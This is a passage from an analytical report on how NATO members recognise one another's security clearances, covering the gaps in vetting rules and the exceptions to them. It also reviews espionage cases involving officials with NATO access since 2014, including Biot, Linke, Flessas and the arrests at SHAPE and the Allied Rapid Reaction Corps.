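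*Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019), a paper from the Tallinn research centre ICDS, counted 20 convictions of Russian spies in Estonia since 2009, against very few in other NATO countries. The Record cites a Swedish defence research agency's finding that Estonia accounted for almost half of all counter-intelligence convictions in Europe between 2011 and 2021. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, then president, joked that either no other EU country had moles or no other EU country was doing anything about them. The figures only partly support him. Estonia may have more spies to catch because it borders Russia and is an obvious target, and countries that exchange or expel spies will have few convictions however many they find.

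Estonia has not always been so open. BuzzFeed News found that its security service disclosed four spying convictions only in a later annual report. Estonia has also exchanged convicted spies with Russia. Simm claimed that a Russian deputy foreign minister had dined with an Estonian minister in a Tallinn restaurant and discussed exchanging him. Simm is the only known source for this claim.

He served his sentence in Tartu instead. Courts repeatedly refused to release him early. In 2017 one court noted a small risk that he might still pass on things he remembered, according to ERR News' *Simm fights court decision not to release him early*. In December 2019 a court freed him on probation because of his age, his health and the slight chance that he would have access to secrets again. The prison service and the prosecutors supported his release, as ERR News' *Convicted traitor Herman Simm released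 from jail on probation* reported. The justice minister, Raivo Aeg, who had headed the Security Police when it arrested Simm, opposed it.

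## How one state's clearance is accepted by all the others

While Herman Simm ran Estonia's national security authority, the other NATO members accepted the clearances his office confirmed. They were following NATO's rules, which require members to rely on one another's clearance decisions and give them almost no way to check those decisions. The rules now consist of an agreement that members signed in 1997, a security policy that the North Atlantic Council revised in November 2020, and a personnel directive that the Security Committee approved the same month.

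### The 1997 agreement

The members signed the agreement in Brussels on 6 March 1997 to replace the promise they had carried over into the 1955 policy. New members must accede to it separately from NATO's founding treaty. Finland joined NATO in April 2023, but the agreement took effect there only on 23 August, according to the Finnish Government's decree *Valtioneuvoston asetus tietoturvallisuudesta Pohjois-Atlantin sopimuksen osapuolten välillä tehdystä sopimuksesta ja turvallisuussäännöistä* (2023), which prints the agreement's full text in English and Finnish.

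Article 2 requires each state to set up a national security authority and to apply standards that give classified information "a common degree of protection". Article 3 requires each state to ensure that its own nationals are "appropriately cleared" before they start official work involving information classified Confidential or above. Its procedures must establish whether a person's loyalty and trustworthiness allow access without "an unacceptable risk to security". Each state must also help the others with their clearance enquiries on request.

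The agreement does not define "appropriately" or "unacceptable", and none of its nine articles expressly obliges a member to accept another's clearance. Mutual recognition follows from how the duties fit together. Only Britain has a duty to clear Britons, and the 2020 policy makes access depend on a valid national clearance and a confirmation from the national authorities. Once they give it, NATO has no further test of loyalty to apply.

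The agreement also has no provision for dealing with a state that clears people badly. An unhappy ally may withdraw on a year's notice, but that would be an extreme response to a dispute about vetting. Article 5 lets members make other agreements about the secrets they originate, so an ally can instead share its best material with a few trusted partners.

### One recruit's path to a classified paper

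The invented British analyst who was to read a NATO SECRET paper on North Sea cables can apply to the International Staff because Britain is a NATO member. NATO accepts applications only from nationals of its 32 members, so every recruit has a parent state. After her interview she receives an offer conditional on a medical check and a clearance from Britain. The average wait for a clearance is three to six months, according to a NATO recruitment factsheet.

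Brussels then asks Britain to vet her. Britain does not accept speculative requests or requests for a higher level than the job needs. The analyst has 30 days to complete her questionnaire online before the system deletes her application. How thoroughly Britain must check her depends on the classification of the papers she will read. The table shows the directive's minimum requirement for each level and the type of British vetting that covers it.

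| | Confidential and Secret | Cosmic Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Period the enquiries must cover | At least 5 years, or since age 18 if that is shorter | At least 10 years, or 7 with interviews, or since age 18 if that is shorter |
| Questionnaire, identity check, police and security records | Required | Required |
| Finances, education, employment, military service | Where relevant and lawful | Required |
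| Interviews with the person and people who know them | Where relevant and lawful | Listed as required, but see below |
| Longest validity | 10 years | 7 years |
| British vetting | Security Check, about a month | Developed Vetting, about three to six months |

The directive's rule on interviews is ambiguous. It lists them among the requirements for Cosmic Top Secret, but it also sets a longer period of enquiry for cases without them, so a government can apparently skip the interviews if it checks three more years of records.

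Even today's ten-year minimum may not be enough. If France had applied it when it moved Georges Pâques to NATO in 1962, its enquiries would have gone back only to 1952, eight years after he began passing information to the Soviets. They would not have covered his time in Algiers, where people had known about his Soviet friends. A careful service could have gone back further, but no rule would have required it to.

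The directive gives investigators fourteen criteria for judging loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. Four cover people who have taken part in espionage, terrorism or similar acts, who associate with those who do, or who have belonged to or supported groups that seek to overthrow a government by unlawful means. Two cover lies told during vetting and dishonest, disloyal or indiscreet behaviour in general. The rest are criminal offences, breaches of security rules, alcohol abuse, drug abuse, conduct that could expose someone to blackmail, vulnerability to pressure from a foreign service or terrorist group, serious debt or unexplained wealth, and illness that may impair judgement. Investigators may also consider relatives and others who influence the person.

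None of these leads automatically to refusal. A person with debts or a vulnerable relative can still be cleared if their loyalty and reliability are otherwise beyond dispute. This is sensible, because automatic refusal would give applicants a strong reason to hide their problems.

Unexplained wealth counts against an applicant at every clearance level, but the directive requires financial enquiries only for Cosmic Top Secret. A government that made only the required enquiries for a Secret clearance might not learn of such wealth unless the applicant declared it.

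If London is satisfied, it confirms the clearance to Brussels. The International Staff briefs the analyst on her duties, she acknowledges them in writing, and her managers can give her the papers she needs. If she has not started work within 12 months of a new clearance, Brussels must ask London whether it is still valid.

NATO's vacancy notice *Officer, Personnel Security* describes the small office that handles security clearances for civilian staff at the Brussels headquarters. The officer in charge has two direct subordinates, keeps in contact with national authorities and interviews staff whose clearance is in question. The notice describes the office as responsible for "issuing" clearances, which is misleading because national authorities make the decision.

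### What the confirmation leaves out

In the one-page clearance confirmation, the British government declares the analyst "suitable to be entrusted" with information up to the stated level. Officials must normally send the form through official channels, and the analyst may carry it herself only in exceptional circumstances. This makes forgery harder, but it does not help if the official who sends the form is a spy, as Simm was.

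The form does not record what the investigators found or which checks they made. Norway cannot tell from it whether anyone interviewed her, looked at her finances or spoke to her former employers. The form has a line for remarks, but the directive does not require a government to use it.

The official who confirms a clearance may also have had no part in granting it. According to the UK government, Britain's national security authority does not make clearance decisions and cannot overturn them. Other British vetting authorities make those decisions. Granting and confirming clearances were also separate jobs in Estonia under Simm.

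Another gap concerns refusals. A state that withdraws a clearance must warn anyone to whom it had confirmed that clearance, but the directive does not require it to tell the other members when it refuses someone. This usually does no harm, because no other government would be clearing that person for NATO.

Someone with two nationalities could be refused clearance by one state without the other being told. If Britain refused someone who was also Belgian, the directive would not require it to warn Belgium, and the 1997 agreement would oblige Britain to help only if Belgium asked. The directive calls for "special attention" to dual nationals, including those whose other nationality is from outside NATO. Under the directive, there is no reason in principle to refuse them if the state granting the clearance is satisfied that there is no conflict of loyalty.

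A short form protects a security service's sources and the official's privacy. An official who has recovered from a drinking problem, and whom London has judged reliable, should not have to share that history with 31 other governments.

However, the form could list the checks without disclosing the results. If it had boxes for an interview, a financial check and enquiries with referees, Norway would learn much more about the analyst's clearance than it does from the present form. Allies could also use the boxes to rank one another's vetting, which some governments would probably dislike.

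### When doubts arise later

NATO's security policy states that assessment of a person continues after clearance. The analyst's employer is responsible for her aftercare, although only London can withdraw her clearance. Under the directive, managers should notice worrying behaviour, cleared staff should report changes in their circumstances, and monitoring of computer systems and secure areas should detect unauthorised activity. Where appropriate, the NATO Office of Security must inform national authorities of damaging information about their nationals.

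The British guidance describes a clearance as an assessment made at the time of vetting and says that the vetting authorities rely on the employer to monitor the person and report problems. The British authorities therefore cannot easily see how the analyst behaves in Brussels, and her employer there cannot see what they found when they vetted her. A small worry on each side might add up to a serious one, but nobody could connect the two until one side reported its own.

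The directive does not cover the case where Brussels reports a serious concern and London decides that the analyst is still trustworthy. Under the policy's general procedure, disputes between a national authority and a NATO body go to the NATO Office of Security and, if it cannot settle them, to the Security Committee. Britain has a representative on that committee, and NATO committees work by consensus, so the other members could not outvote London. The analyst's managers could still stop giving her sensitive papers.

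A single Secret clearance today could also cover all of the roughly five years that the spy Hugh Hambleton spent at NATO headquarters. The directive's minimum for renewing one is a new questionnaire and checks of the employer's records and government files, with no interview.

An interview is optional when a Cosmic Top Secret clearance is renewed. If a member of staff lives abroad throughout, the directive recommends considering interviews with at least two people who know them, but only at the second renewal. With seven-year clearances, that could be 14 years after the person left home. This is a weak rule for an organisation whose staff mostly live abroad, because the longer they stay, the less their own government knows about their daily lives.

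### Does "cleared" mean the same thing everywhere?

At Secret level, a British Security Check includes an interview only in certain cases, so the analyst could read Norwegian intelligence without having spoken to an investigator. A country that interviewed every applicant for a Secret clearance would send NATO the same form. At the higher level, Britain is stricter than the directive. Developed Vetting always includes an interview, while the directive's wording can be read as allowing clearance without one.

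The directive does not mention polygraph tests, which some American intelligence agencies require for their own employees. It is disputed how well the tests detect lies. An American who moved to NATO from one of these agencies might have passed a test that a British or Estonian colleague had never taken, but their clearances would count equally.

National law also affects how easily an authority can refuse a clearance. When Estonia vetted Simm in 1995, before it joined NATO, it could reject him only for reasons that would survive a challenge in court. The directive allows such differences, because investigators must apply the fourteen criteria "in accordance with national laws and regulations". It instructs authorities to weigh the risks of each case but sets no standard of proof, so two honest authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same file.

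Governments differ even on who needs a clearance. NATO does not require one for Restricted information, but some members do under their own laws. An annex to tender papers from NCIA (2023), the agency that buys and runs NATO's communication systems, covers these national requirements for contractors and states that they must not impose extra obligations on other member states or their companies. A government with a stricter rule can therefore apply it at home but cannot make an ally's contractors follow it.

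Other differences are administrative. Only some governments can extend an old clearance or issue an interim one while they finish their checks. NATO warns candidates that their national authorities may charge them a fee. NATO's guidance for interns, updated in March 2023, gives an average wait of six to eight months, much longer than the month Britain needs for an ordinary Security Check. The longer wait could be due to more thorough checks or a longer queue.

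Allied Command Transformation, a NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, requires recruits to pass a third-party background check as well as obtain a national clearance. The check may do little more than confirm their qualifications and previous jobs, but it shows that a NATO employer can make enquiries without reopening a government's decision.

The confirmation therefore means only that Britain says it has followed NATO's rules and found no risk it considered unacceptable. If Britain is honest and competent, Norway can be confident that the minimum checks were done, but it cannot know whether Britain did anything more.

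### Why the allies accept it anyway

The practical case for recognition is strong. Suppose each of the 32 members sends one delegate to a meeting on a Secret paper. If every government insisted on clearing the other 31 delegates itself, the meeting would require 992 clearance decisions on top of the 32 that the delegates' own governments had already made. If each check took a month, the British average, a new delegate could not replace a sick colleague at short notice. Under the present rules, the replacement can attend once their own government confirms their existing clearance.

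Repeating the checks would also reveal little, because all 31 governments would depend on the same British records. They could learn something new by interviewing the analyst and her colleagues, but the thirty-first interview would be unlikely to reveal much that the first two had missed.

States accept each other's clearances as much to protect their sovereignty as to limit cost. A government that demanded to examine British vetting files would have to let Britain examine its own. Most governments would rather accept some uncertainty about foreign officials than let another government judge their citizens.

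The main weakness of recognition is that it gives states an incentive to spend less on vetting. A state that pays for thorough vetting protects its allies' secrets, but its own secrets are only as safe as the least careful ally that receives them. If it did the minimum instead, it would save money and its allies would still accept its clearances. Inspections that don't examine individual files do little to correct this.

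The members could reduce the problem without creating a common vetting service. The Security Committee could make an interview and a financial check compulsory for Secret clearances. Every government would then have to do more vetting, but it would keep its own files. Vetting would become slower and more expensive, and Britain would have to change a system that usually clears people in a month. That seems reasonable for the people who handle an alliance's war plans, but it may be too much for the many staff who only occasionally see a Secret paper.

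### Access without a full clearance

Even the minimum has exceptions, and the most common is probably late renewal. If the analyst's clearance expires before London has finished renewing it, Brussels first asks for an extension or an interim clearance, where British law allows one. It may also decide on its own authority to let her keep working, as long as London confirms that the renewal is under way and the NATO body accepts the risk. Brussels must review that decision every six months, but the directive does not limit the number of reviews, so a slow national authority could leave someone working on an expired clearance for years.

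New staff can similarly start before their vetting is finished. A parent state that has found no apparent risk may grant interim access before it completes its first investigation. Someone with a lower clearance may take up a post that needs a higher one once the process of getting it has begun. A one-star general or civilian equivalent may also give a person one-off access to specific papers one grade above their clearance, if the supervisor gives a compelling reason in writing. These exceptions are fairly safe because a government has already checked, or begun to check, the people involved.

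Interpreters are a bigger exception. If a mission needs a native speaker and no cleared one is available, the head of a NATO body or headquarters division may admit an interpreter without the appropriate clearance. The interpreter may come from outside the alliance and may see specific papers up to Cosmic Top Secret, but may not use NATO's classified computer systems, apart from any set up solely for that task. The security office keeps a record and periodically sends it to the NATO Office of Security. The exception exists because NATO could not otherwise operate among people whose language no cleared person speaks. But a hostile service that knew which languages NATO lacked would know which speakers to try to recruit.

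In war, international tension or another emergency, governments and heads of NATO bodies may also authorize access in writing for people without the required clearance, if it is absolutely necessary and there is no reasonable doubt about their loyalty. For Cosmic Top Secret papers, they should if possible choose people who already have access to national Top Secret or NATO SECRET material.

Citizens of countries outside NATO can gain access by serving in a member's armed forces or government. An Australian officer on the staff of a British headquarters might qualify if Britain had legal control over the officer and was willing to share its own secrets of a similar kind and grade with Australia. The officer's vetting would have to be at least as strict as a NATO national's, but Australia could issue the clearance. The access must support a specific NATO operation, mission, activity or programme,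 and it excludes nuclear information and other special categories. The rule is easier for Canada's permanent residents, whom NATO treats as nationals of a member state for this purpose.

The broadest exception covers senior politicians and judges. If national law requires no clearance, a minister may read Cosmic Top Secret papers without anyone having checked the minister's debts, relatives or foreign contacts. NATO requires only a security briefing and a need to know. A democracy has good reason for this, since a security service that could veto ministers would have power over the voters' choice. The exception still carries a risk, because a foreign intelligence service has as much reason to recruit a minister as a secretary.

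## National officials with NATO access recruited since 2014

Most people who read NATO's classified papers work for their own governments, in ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. When a British analyst works for NATO in Brussels, NATO watches her behaviour and the British government holds her vetting file. An officer working for his own government in Rome or Athens has that government doing both, and it also investigates and prosecutes him if he spies. The allies whose secrets he reads learn of a problem only if that government tells them or their own intelligence services discover it.

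This section covers seven cases that have come to light since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, five involving Russia and two involving China. Courts have convicted Frederico Carvalhão Gil of Portugal, Deniss Metsavas and Tarmo Kõuts of Estonia, and Walter Biot of Italy. Bulgarian prosecutors accused a group of military officials in 2021. The German intelligence officer Carsten Linke was still on trial in October 2026. The Greek colonel Christos Flessas has confessed, but the press still described him as a suspect when Greece dismissed him in November 2026.

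### Portugal, Estonia and Bulgaria

Carvalhão Gil was an officer in Portugal's domestic security service. Italian police arrested him in Rome in May 2016 while he was meeting a Russian intelligence officer, and a court in Lisbon later sentenced him to more than seven years in prison for espionage and corruption. Like Herman Simm, he met his handler abroad, where his own service would have found it harder to watch him.

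Metsavas, a major in the Estonian army, had worked for the GRU since 2007, well before the Crimean crisis. He said that after he spent a night with a woman on a trip to Russia, officers threatened him with a rape charge unless he cooperated. Estonia arrested him in September 2018. The following February, a court sentenced him to 15 and a half years in prison and convicted his father in the same case.

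Estonia had tried to reduce this kind of blackmail in 1995, when it offered former KGB staff secrecy in return for a confession. An officer caught in a trap needs a similar way out, because the threat is much less effective if he can report it at once and keep his career. NATO's directive doesn't make this easy, because conduct that invites blackmail counts against a person. A government may still clear him, but a frightened officer abroad may not count on that.

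In March 2021 Bulgarian prosecutors announced the arrest of six people and alleged that a former military intelligence officer had run a network of serving and retired defence officials. They also alleged that his wife, who had Russian citizenship as well, was his link to the Russian embassy. If the allegations are true, someone the officials knew from work recruited them, and such an approach is harder to recognise as hostile than one from a stranger.

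### Walter Biot

Biot's case is the best documented of the seven, because Italian courts examined it in six judgments. He was a frigate captain (equivalent to commander) in a strategic analysis section of the Defence Staff in Rome. According to *Lo spionaggio militare e il caso Walter Biot* (Bissattini, 2026), a legal study of the judgments, he was also the section's security officer. Like Simm, who held a much more senior post, he was supposed to help protect the papers he gave away.

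Italy's domestic intelligence agency, AISI, warned that information might be leaking from the office. A hidden camera filmed Biot there from 16 March 2021, and on three days it recorded him photographing documents on paper and on a computer screen. He took out the memory card, wrapped it in the leaflet from a box of medicine, put it in the box and left with it.

On 30 March police followed Biot to a car park in Rome, where Dmitry Ostroukhov, a diplomat at the Russian embassy, got into his car. After a short drive Ostroukhov got out, and the police found the card on him. In Biot's car they found 5,000 euros in another box of the same medicine, and at Biot's home they found the phone he had used.

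The card held 181 images of 19 documents, of which 13 were secret or restricted. Nine of the 13 belonged to NATO, and seven of those were NATO SECRET. They included reviews of how well naval operations were working, with suggested corrections, two risk assessments of particular operations, and air surveillance material listing each member's contributions. Biot had therefore sold information about other countries' forces as well as Italy's.

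The Italian government's first public account was milder. According to ANSA's *Navy 'spy' didn't have access to operations docs* (2021), the defence minister, Lorenzo Guerini, told parliament on 8 April that Biot's post authorised him to see classified material but gave him no access to documents on military operations. Officers of the Defence Staff examined the card the next day to determine how its contents were classified, and the courts later heard that it held reviews of operations then under way. Guerini may have been using "operations" in a narrower sense, but an ally that relied on his statement would have underestimated what it had lost.

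Biot's motive was probably money. His wife said he was desperate about the family's finances, according to ANSA's *Italian Navy 'spy' was desperate says wife* (2021), and his lawyer spoke of a deep personal crisis. The judge who first considered the case called Biot extremely dangerous and said his activity was neither sporadic nor isolated (Blitz Quotidiano printed both versions). Biot declined to answer questions. If his wife was right, he had the kind of trouble that NATO's directive asks managers to notice, but colleagues are unlikely to report their section's security officer.

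Nobody has established when Russia recruited him. The military charges covered only the exchange and the days just before it. The civilian appeal court sensibly inferred that proposals, promises and earlier meetings must have come first, because he would not have let a "perfect stranger" into his car.

The trials also showed how a national court can punish the theft of documents it is not allowed to read. The 1951 Ottawa agreement on NATO's legal status makes the alliance's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are. Italian judges took this to mean that the NATO documents could not be shown in court. Instead, officers who had examined the card described each document's type and classification without revealing its contents.

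Biot's lawyers objected that the lower courts had relied blindly on the witnesses. The objection mattered because if the card had been empty, Biot would have been guilty of fraud rather than espionage. Italy's highest appeal court, the Court of Cassation, answered that the hidden camera had recorded NATO's emblem on some of the papers, that the defence had been able to cross-examine the witnesses, and that the judges needed to know only that the papers concerned military defence. It also accepted that the lower courts did not need to ask NATO to release the papers, although a procedure for this exists.

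The argument is convincing here because the police had the film, the card, the phone and the cash. It would be much weaker against a defendant caught with less evidence, since a conviction could then rest on testimony from officials of the ministry that had lost the papers.

Military and civilian courts both sentenced Walter Biot for passing secrets to Russia in the same exchange. A military tribunal gave him 30 years in 2023, an appeal reduced this to 29 years and two months, and the Court of Cassation made the sentence final on 20 November 2024, according to ANSA's *Navy officer Biot gets 29 yrs for passing secrets to Russia* (2024). A civilian court had meanwhile sentenced him to 20 years, which the Court of Cassation upheld in May 2026. The judges saw no overlap because the military offences concern only military secrets, while the civilian ones also cover political espionage. Maciocchi's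 *Walter Biot, 20-year sentence for espionage confirmed* reports that the civilian charges also included corruption.

Biot must serve both terms, a total of 49 years and two months, unless a court adjusts them during enforcement. Rainer Rupp received a 12-year sentence for photographing NATO papers for more than a decade. The punishment for spying on the alliance therefore depends heavily on which member tries the case.

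### Carsten Linke

Linke, whom German courts and media call Carsten L., headed a unit in the technical intelligence department of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Police arrested him on 22 December 2022. Prosecutors have charged him and a businessman, Arthur E., with treason in an especially serious form. The charges are still unproven.

The two men, both former soldiers, met at a sports club barbecue in May 2021, according to tagesschau's *In russischen Diensten?*. In September 2022 they met a Russian businessman at a restaurant on Lake Starnberg, and Linke agreed to obtain documents for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. He printed nine BND documents or photographed them on his screen, and Arthur E. took them to Moscow. The FSB paid Linke 450,000 euros and Arthur E. 400,000. On this account, Linke spied for about three months.

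Linke said nothing in court until the 19th day of the trial, when he denied the treason charge. He dated his first meeting with Arthur E. to August 2022, more than a year later than the prosecutors did. According to tagesschau's *Vertrauen in einen "Hochstapler"*, Linke said he had wanted Arthur E. as a BND source and had arranged for the service to register him. Linke's lawyers called Arthur E. an impostor who had used a forged diplomatic pass to avoid parking rules.

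Arthur E. has admitted his part and is the main witness against Linke. tagesschau's *Das Jetset-Leben des Arthur E* found him consistent in saying that Linke took part willingly, but inconsistent on whether he received the documents on paper or as photographs. He refused to answer questions from the prosecutors or Linke's lawyers, which makes it harder for the court to test his account. The case will therefore depend on how well other evidence supports it.

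Linke's defence points to a difficulty in supervising intelligence officers. A manager in most ministries would worry about an official who spent his evenings with a gem dealer who had Russian friends, but meeting such people can be part of a BND officer's job, and registering a contact as a source gives the officer an innocent reason for further meetings. A service can reduce this risk by requiring a second officer to attend meetings with new sources, though that takes staff and may frighten the sources away.

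The trial opened in December 2023. ZDFheute's *Spionage und offene Wasserhähne* (October 2026) described it as continuing, and the Berlin courts' weekly hearing list, *Wochenplan ausgewählte Verhandlungen in Strafsachen für die interessierte Öffentlichkeit* (2026), showed dates running to 7 January 2027. Germany's allies have waited nearly four years since the arrest for a court's finding on what the BND lost. ZDFheute wrote its article because police had just arrested August Hanning, a former president of the BND, on suspicion of attempted treason and working for an intelligence service.

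Prosecutors in the Linke case said they had gathered evidence with the FBI, according to DW, and FBI officers questioned Arthur E. before he flew back to Munich in January 2023. Neither fact shows who first suspected Linke.

The BND has also lost secrets to the United States. Its employee Markus R. gave the CIA more than 200 documents between 2008 and 2014 for at least 80,000 euros, and a German court sentenced him to eight years. An ally's intelligence service can be the best source of warnings about a spy, but the spy may also be working for that service.

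### Two cases for China

The case of Kõuts, a marine scientist from Tallinn, shows that a useful recruit need not be a soldier or professional spy. He held a clearance and sat on the scientific committee of a NATO centre in Italy for undersea research, a subject that mattered to any navy trying to hide or find submarines. Chinese military intelligence recruited him in 2018. Estonia arrested him in September 2020, and in March 2021 an Estonian court sentenced him to three years in prison for working for the Chinese.

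Flessas, 54, commanded a training squadron for telecommunications and electronics in the Athens suburb of Kavouri. He was also a NATO-accredited evaluator of communication and information systems. *Висш гръцки военен е арестуван за шпионаж за Китай*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, says he had access to NATO and Greek military networks and to projects on air radar, arms supply and allied operational planning. Greek officers arrested him at a military base on 5 February 2026.

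The investigation began with a warning from abroad, which TRT World attributes to a Western national security agency and Greek media attribute to the CIA. Greece's National Intelligence Service then spent four months building a case, according to Евроком's *Полковник от ВВС на Гърция е пред доживотен затвор* (2026), which relays an article in Newsweek. Many of these foreign reports repeat the same few Greek and British ones, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

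Flessas told a military judge that a contact on LinkedIn had approached him first. His public profile described his three decades as an officer and his interest in cybersecurity, so a recruiter could have picked him out without any secret source. The two met on the margins of a NATO conference in Europe. His handlers later gave him a device that photographed, encrypted and sent documents, and paid him for each transmission. Reported payments range from 5,000 euros to 17,500 dollars.

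Accounts differ on when and how Flessas agreed to spy. *Grški letalski častnik vohunil za Kitajsko, grozi mu dosmrtna ječa*, a Slovenian report based on the Guardian, dates his recruitment to 2025. Flessas said that Chinese officers forced him into it on a trip to China in 2024. UNN's *Greek Air Force Colonel arrested for spying for China* reported his lawyer as saying that he thought he was working with a private company until his hosts demanded NATO documents and mentioned his family. Either date means he spied for at most about two years.

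Greek military sources said Flessas had not declared the trip, while he said his superiors had approved it. If he hid it, he broke a basic duty to report contacts that might put him at risk. If his superiors approved it, they knew an officer with access to NATO networks was going to China, and somebody should have questioned him carefully when he returned.

He has accepted responsibility and asked for a fair punishment, but said he became involved "unknowingly and without intent". Investigators suspected him of trying to recruit other officers, which he denied, saying he had no accomplices. UNN and Сега put the maximum penalty at 20 years, while Евроком and the Slovenian report mention life imprisonment. Greece dismissed him from the air force by presidential decree, on the proposal of the defence minister, Nikos Dendias (Haberler's *Çin'e gizli bilgi sızdıran 54 yaşındaki Yunan askeri personel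 azledildi* (2026)). The official gazette published the decree, which did not decide his guilt, on 9 November 2026, according to Χατζηγιάννης (2026), in *Αποτάχθηκε o Έλληνας σμήναρχος που κατηγορήθηκε για κατασκοπεία υπερ της Κίνας*.

### The cases compared

| Person and recipient | Access | Reported reason | Recruitment to arrest | First known warning | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
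| Carvalhão Gil, Russia | Portuguese intelligence papers | Money | Unclear | Unclear | Convicted |
| Metsavas, Russia | Estonian and NATO military secrets | Threat of a rape charge, by his account | 2007 to 2018 | Unclear | Convicted; 15 and a half years |
| Biot, Russia | NATO SECRET | Money and family difficulties | Unclear | AISI, Italy's domestic service | Convicted; 29 years and two months, plus 20 years |
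| Bulgarian officials, Russia (alleged) | Military intelligence and defence papers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Accused in 2021 |
| Linke, Russia (alleged) | BND technical intelligence | Money, say prosecutors | About three months, say prosecutors | Unclear; the FBI helped gather evidence | On trial, October 2026 |
| Kõuts, China | Clearance for Estonian and NATO secrets | Money | 2018 to 2020 | Unclear | Convicted; three years |
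| Flessas, China | NATO and Greek military networks | Money; also threats, by his account | One to two years | An allied service, reportedly the CIA | Confessed; dismissed in 2026 |

Money is the most common motive, though some of the sums were small for the risk involved. Biot received 5,000 euros for papers and was imprisoned. Threats are the second most common, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the accused, who have good reason to present themselves as victims. Simm later withdrew his claim of blackmail.

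Relatives figured in several of the cases. Metsavas's father was convicted with him, Bulgarian prosecutors described one man's wife as the link to an embassy, and Flessas said his handlers had brought up his relatives. Vetting officers can ask about relatives, but they cannot tell from a list of names which ones might later act as couriers or be used as leverage. The Estonian Security Police thought resentment had helped drive Simm, but it is harder to establish in these seven cases.

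Flessas had been an officer for about 30 years, Biot was a senior naval officer, and Linke had worked for the BND for many years. If each began to spy when the evidence suggests, the original check could not have found it because he had not yet started. Pâques and Rupp, by contrast, had been recruited by the Soviet bloc before they reached NATO.

Clearance renewals would not have helped much either. A Secret clearance can last ten years, so someone who starts spying at a random point in that period and is arrested two years later has only a one-in-five chance of facing a renewal before arrest. For someone arrested after three months, the chance is one in 40. Metsavas is the exception because he spied for 11 years, longer than the whole cycle, but he had a strong reason to leave the threat out of his renewal questionnaire.

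The foreign warning in the Flessas case fits an older pattern. A defector in American hands exposed Pâques, and Lithuanian officers gave Estonia a lead on Simm. In the Biot case, however, the first known alert came from Italy's own service, AISI. Italian law forbids investigators to cite preventive wiretaps in their case files, so the trial record may omit whatever first made AISI suspicious, including any help from an ally. These public cases are too few to show that allies usually notice first.

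Small NATO members still run a risk when they depend on foreign warnings. A large intelligence service is the most likely to see stolen papers arrive in Moscow or Beijing, and it may wait before passing on what it knows, because a quick arrest could reveal how it found out. Meanwhile the official who took the papers keeps his clearance, and the other allies keep sending papers to his ministry.

A government can act earlier on its own premises. Biot photographed NATO papers with an ordinary phone, and prosecutors say Linke photographed a screen. Rupp had to carry documents home to copy them, but a phone lets an insider copy dozens of pages without taking them out of the room. Keeping phones out of offices that handle secrets and recording who opens which file would make this harder, and neither requires judging an officer's loyalty. AISI's warning led to a camera in Biot's office, which recorded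 him within ten days.

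## Suspected spies inside NATO commands, and who arrests and tries them

Walter Biot served in Rome, where his own government could arrest and try him. When a suspect serves at a NATO command abroad, the host country controls the police outside the gate and may want to try the suspect itself. Four cases that have come to light since 2020, at commands in Italy, Belgium and England, show how the suspect's own government, the command and the host work together.

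### Two cases at Naples

In August 2020 Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, confirmed that a senior French officer faced criminal proceedings over a security breach. French media reported that he was a lieutenant-colonel posted to NATO's command in Naples and that investigators suspected him of passing documents to Russian military intelligence. French officers arrested him in France, and Parly said France had started the proceedings itself.

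Because France arrested him at home, it did not need Italian help or have to negotiate over who would try him. But the papers at Naples belonged to the whole alliance, and France's allies depended on French investigators to find out which papers he might have taken.

The other Naples case involved a woman who never worked for NATO. She called herself Maria Adela Kuhfeldt Rivera, said she had been born in Peru, and sold jewellery. In August 2022 the investigative group Bellingcat and its media partners identified her as Olga Kolobova, a GRU officer. She had joined a local Lions Club, a charity, and befriended NATO staff who were members. She left for Moscow in September 2018, and nobody arrested her. The journalists did not establish what secrets, if any, she obtained.

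No clearance rule could have stopped her, because she never applied for a job that required clearance. Only the people who knew her could have reported her, and as a sociable jeweller she gave them little reason to. Staff posted abroad are probably easier to approach this way than officials at home, since they arrive knowing few people and want company.

### The intern at Mons

Published accounts credit a NATO headquarters with noticing something wrong in only one of the four cases, that of the Canadian intern at SHAPE whom Belgium arrested in July 2026. SHAPE's security staff alerted Belgian military intelligence, and Belgian authorities then ran the case. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO intern from Canada arrested on espionage charges in Belgium*, the federal prosecutor, who is responsible for espionage cases, assigned the investigation to the federal judicial police in Charleroi,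 and an investigating judge in Mons then took charge.

Police searched her home and her workplace inside the headquarters on 23 July and arrested her the next day. Prosecutors said they suspected her of spying for "a third country" and of belonging to a criminal organisation, the Associated Press reported. They described her as a Canadian citizen of Chinese origin but did not name the country, and her ancestry is not evidence of which one it was.

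A court kept her in custody after a closed hearing on 28 July. Belgian courts generally review such detention once a month for the first three months (Bronskill, 2026, *Canadian accused of espionage in Belgium to remain in detention*). The suspect appealed against a later decision, and on 31 August an appeal court kept her in custody for another month (The Brussels Times, 2026, *SHAPE intern suspected of spying remains in custody*). These rulings did not decide whether she was guilty.

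Canada could withdraw her clearance, but it could not decide whether she would stay in a Belgian prison.

### The arrest of Brandon Tyner

On 10 November 2026 British counter-terrorism police arrested Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Tyner, a 41-year-old American, near Gloucester in western England. He was a senior human resources officer at the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, a British-led NATO headquarters with 20 contributing countries. The police suspected him of obtaining or disclosing protected information and of assisting a foreign intelligence service, both offences under Britain's National Security Act 2023. They searched two properties and said the allegations related to Russia.

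Miller and Cook (2026) report in *U.S. soldier accused of spying for Russia identified* that a NATO official did not know how much intelligence Tyner could see. Tyner worked in personnel, so he may have known more about his colleagues than about war plans. A hostile service could use such knowledge to choose whom to approach next, as it could with the vetting files that Herman Simm handled in Estonia.

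An American official said no information was believed to have reached Russia, and the Kremlin denied any connection with Tyner. IBTimes UK's *'Betraying the Trust'* cites a New York Times report that the arrest followed a sting operation. If an undercover agent was posing as a Russian officer, the American official and the Kremlin could both be right. But the Kremlin would probably have denied a real recruitment too, and no court has tested any of these accounts.

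The two governments have not disclosed what first drew their attention to Tyner. The FBI credited British and American agencies, none of which belonged to NATO. His headquarters may have helped, but the public evidence points to his parent state and the host state.

### Who had the right to try him

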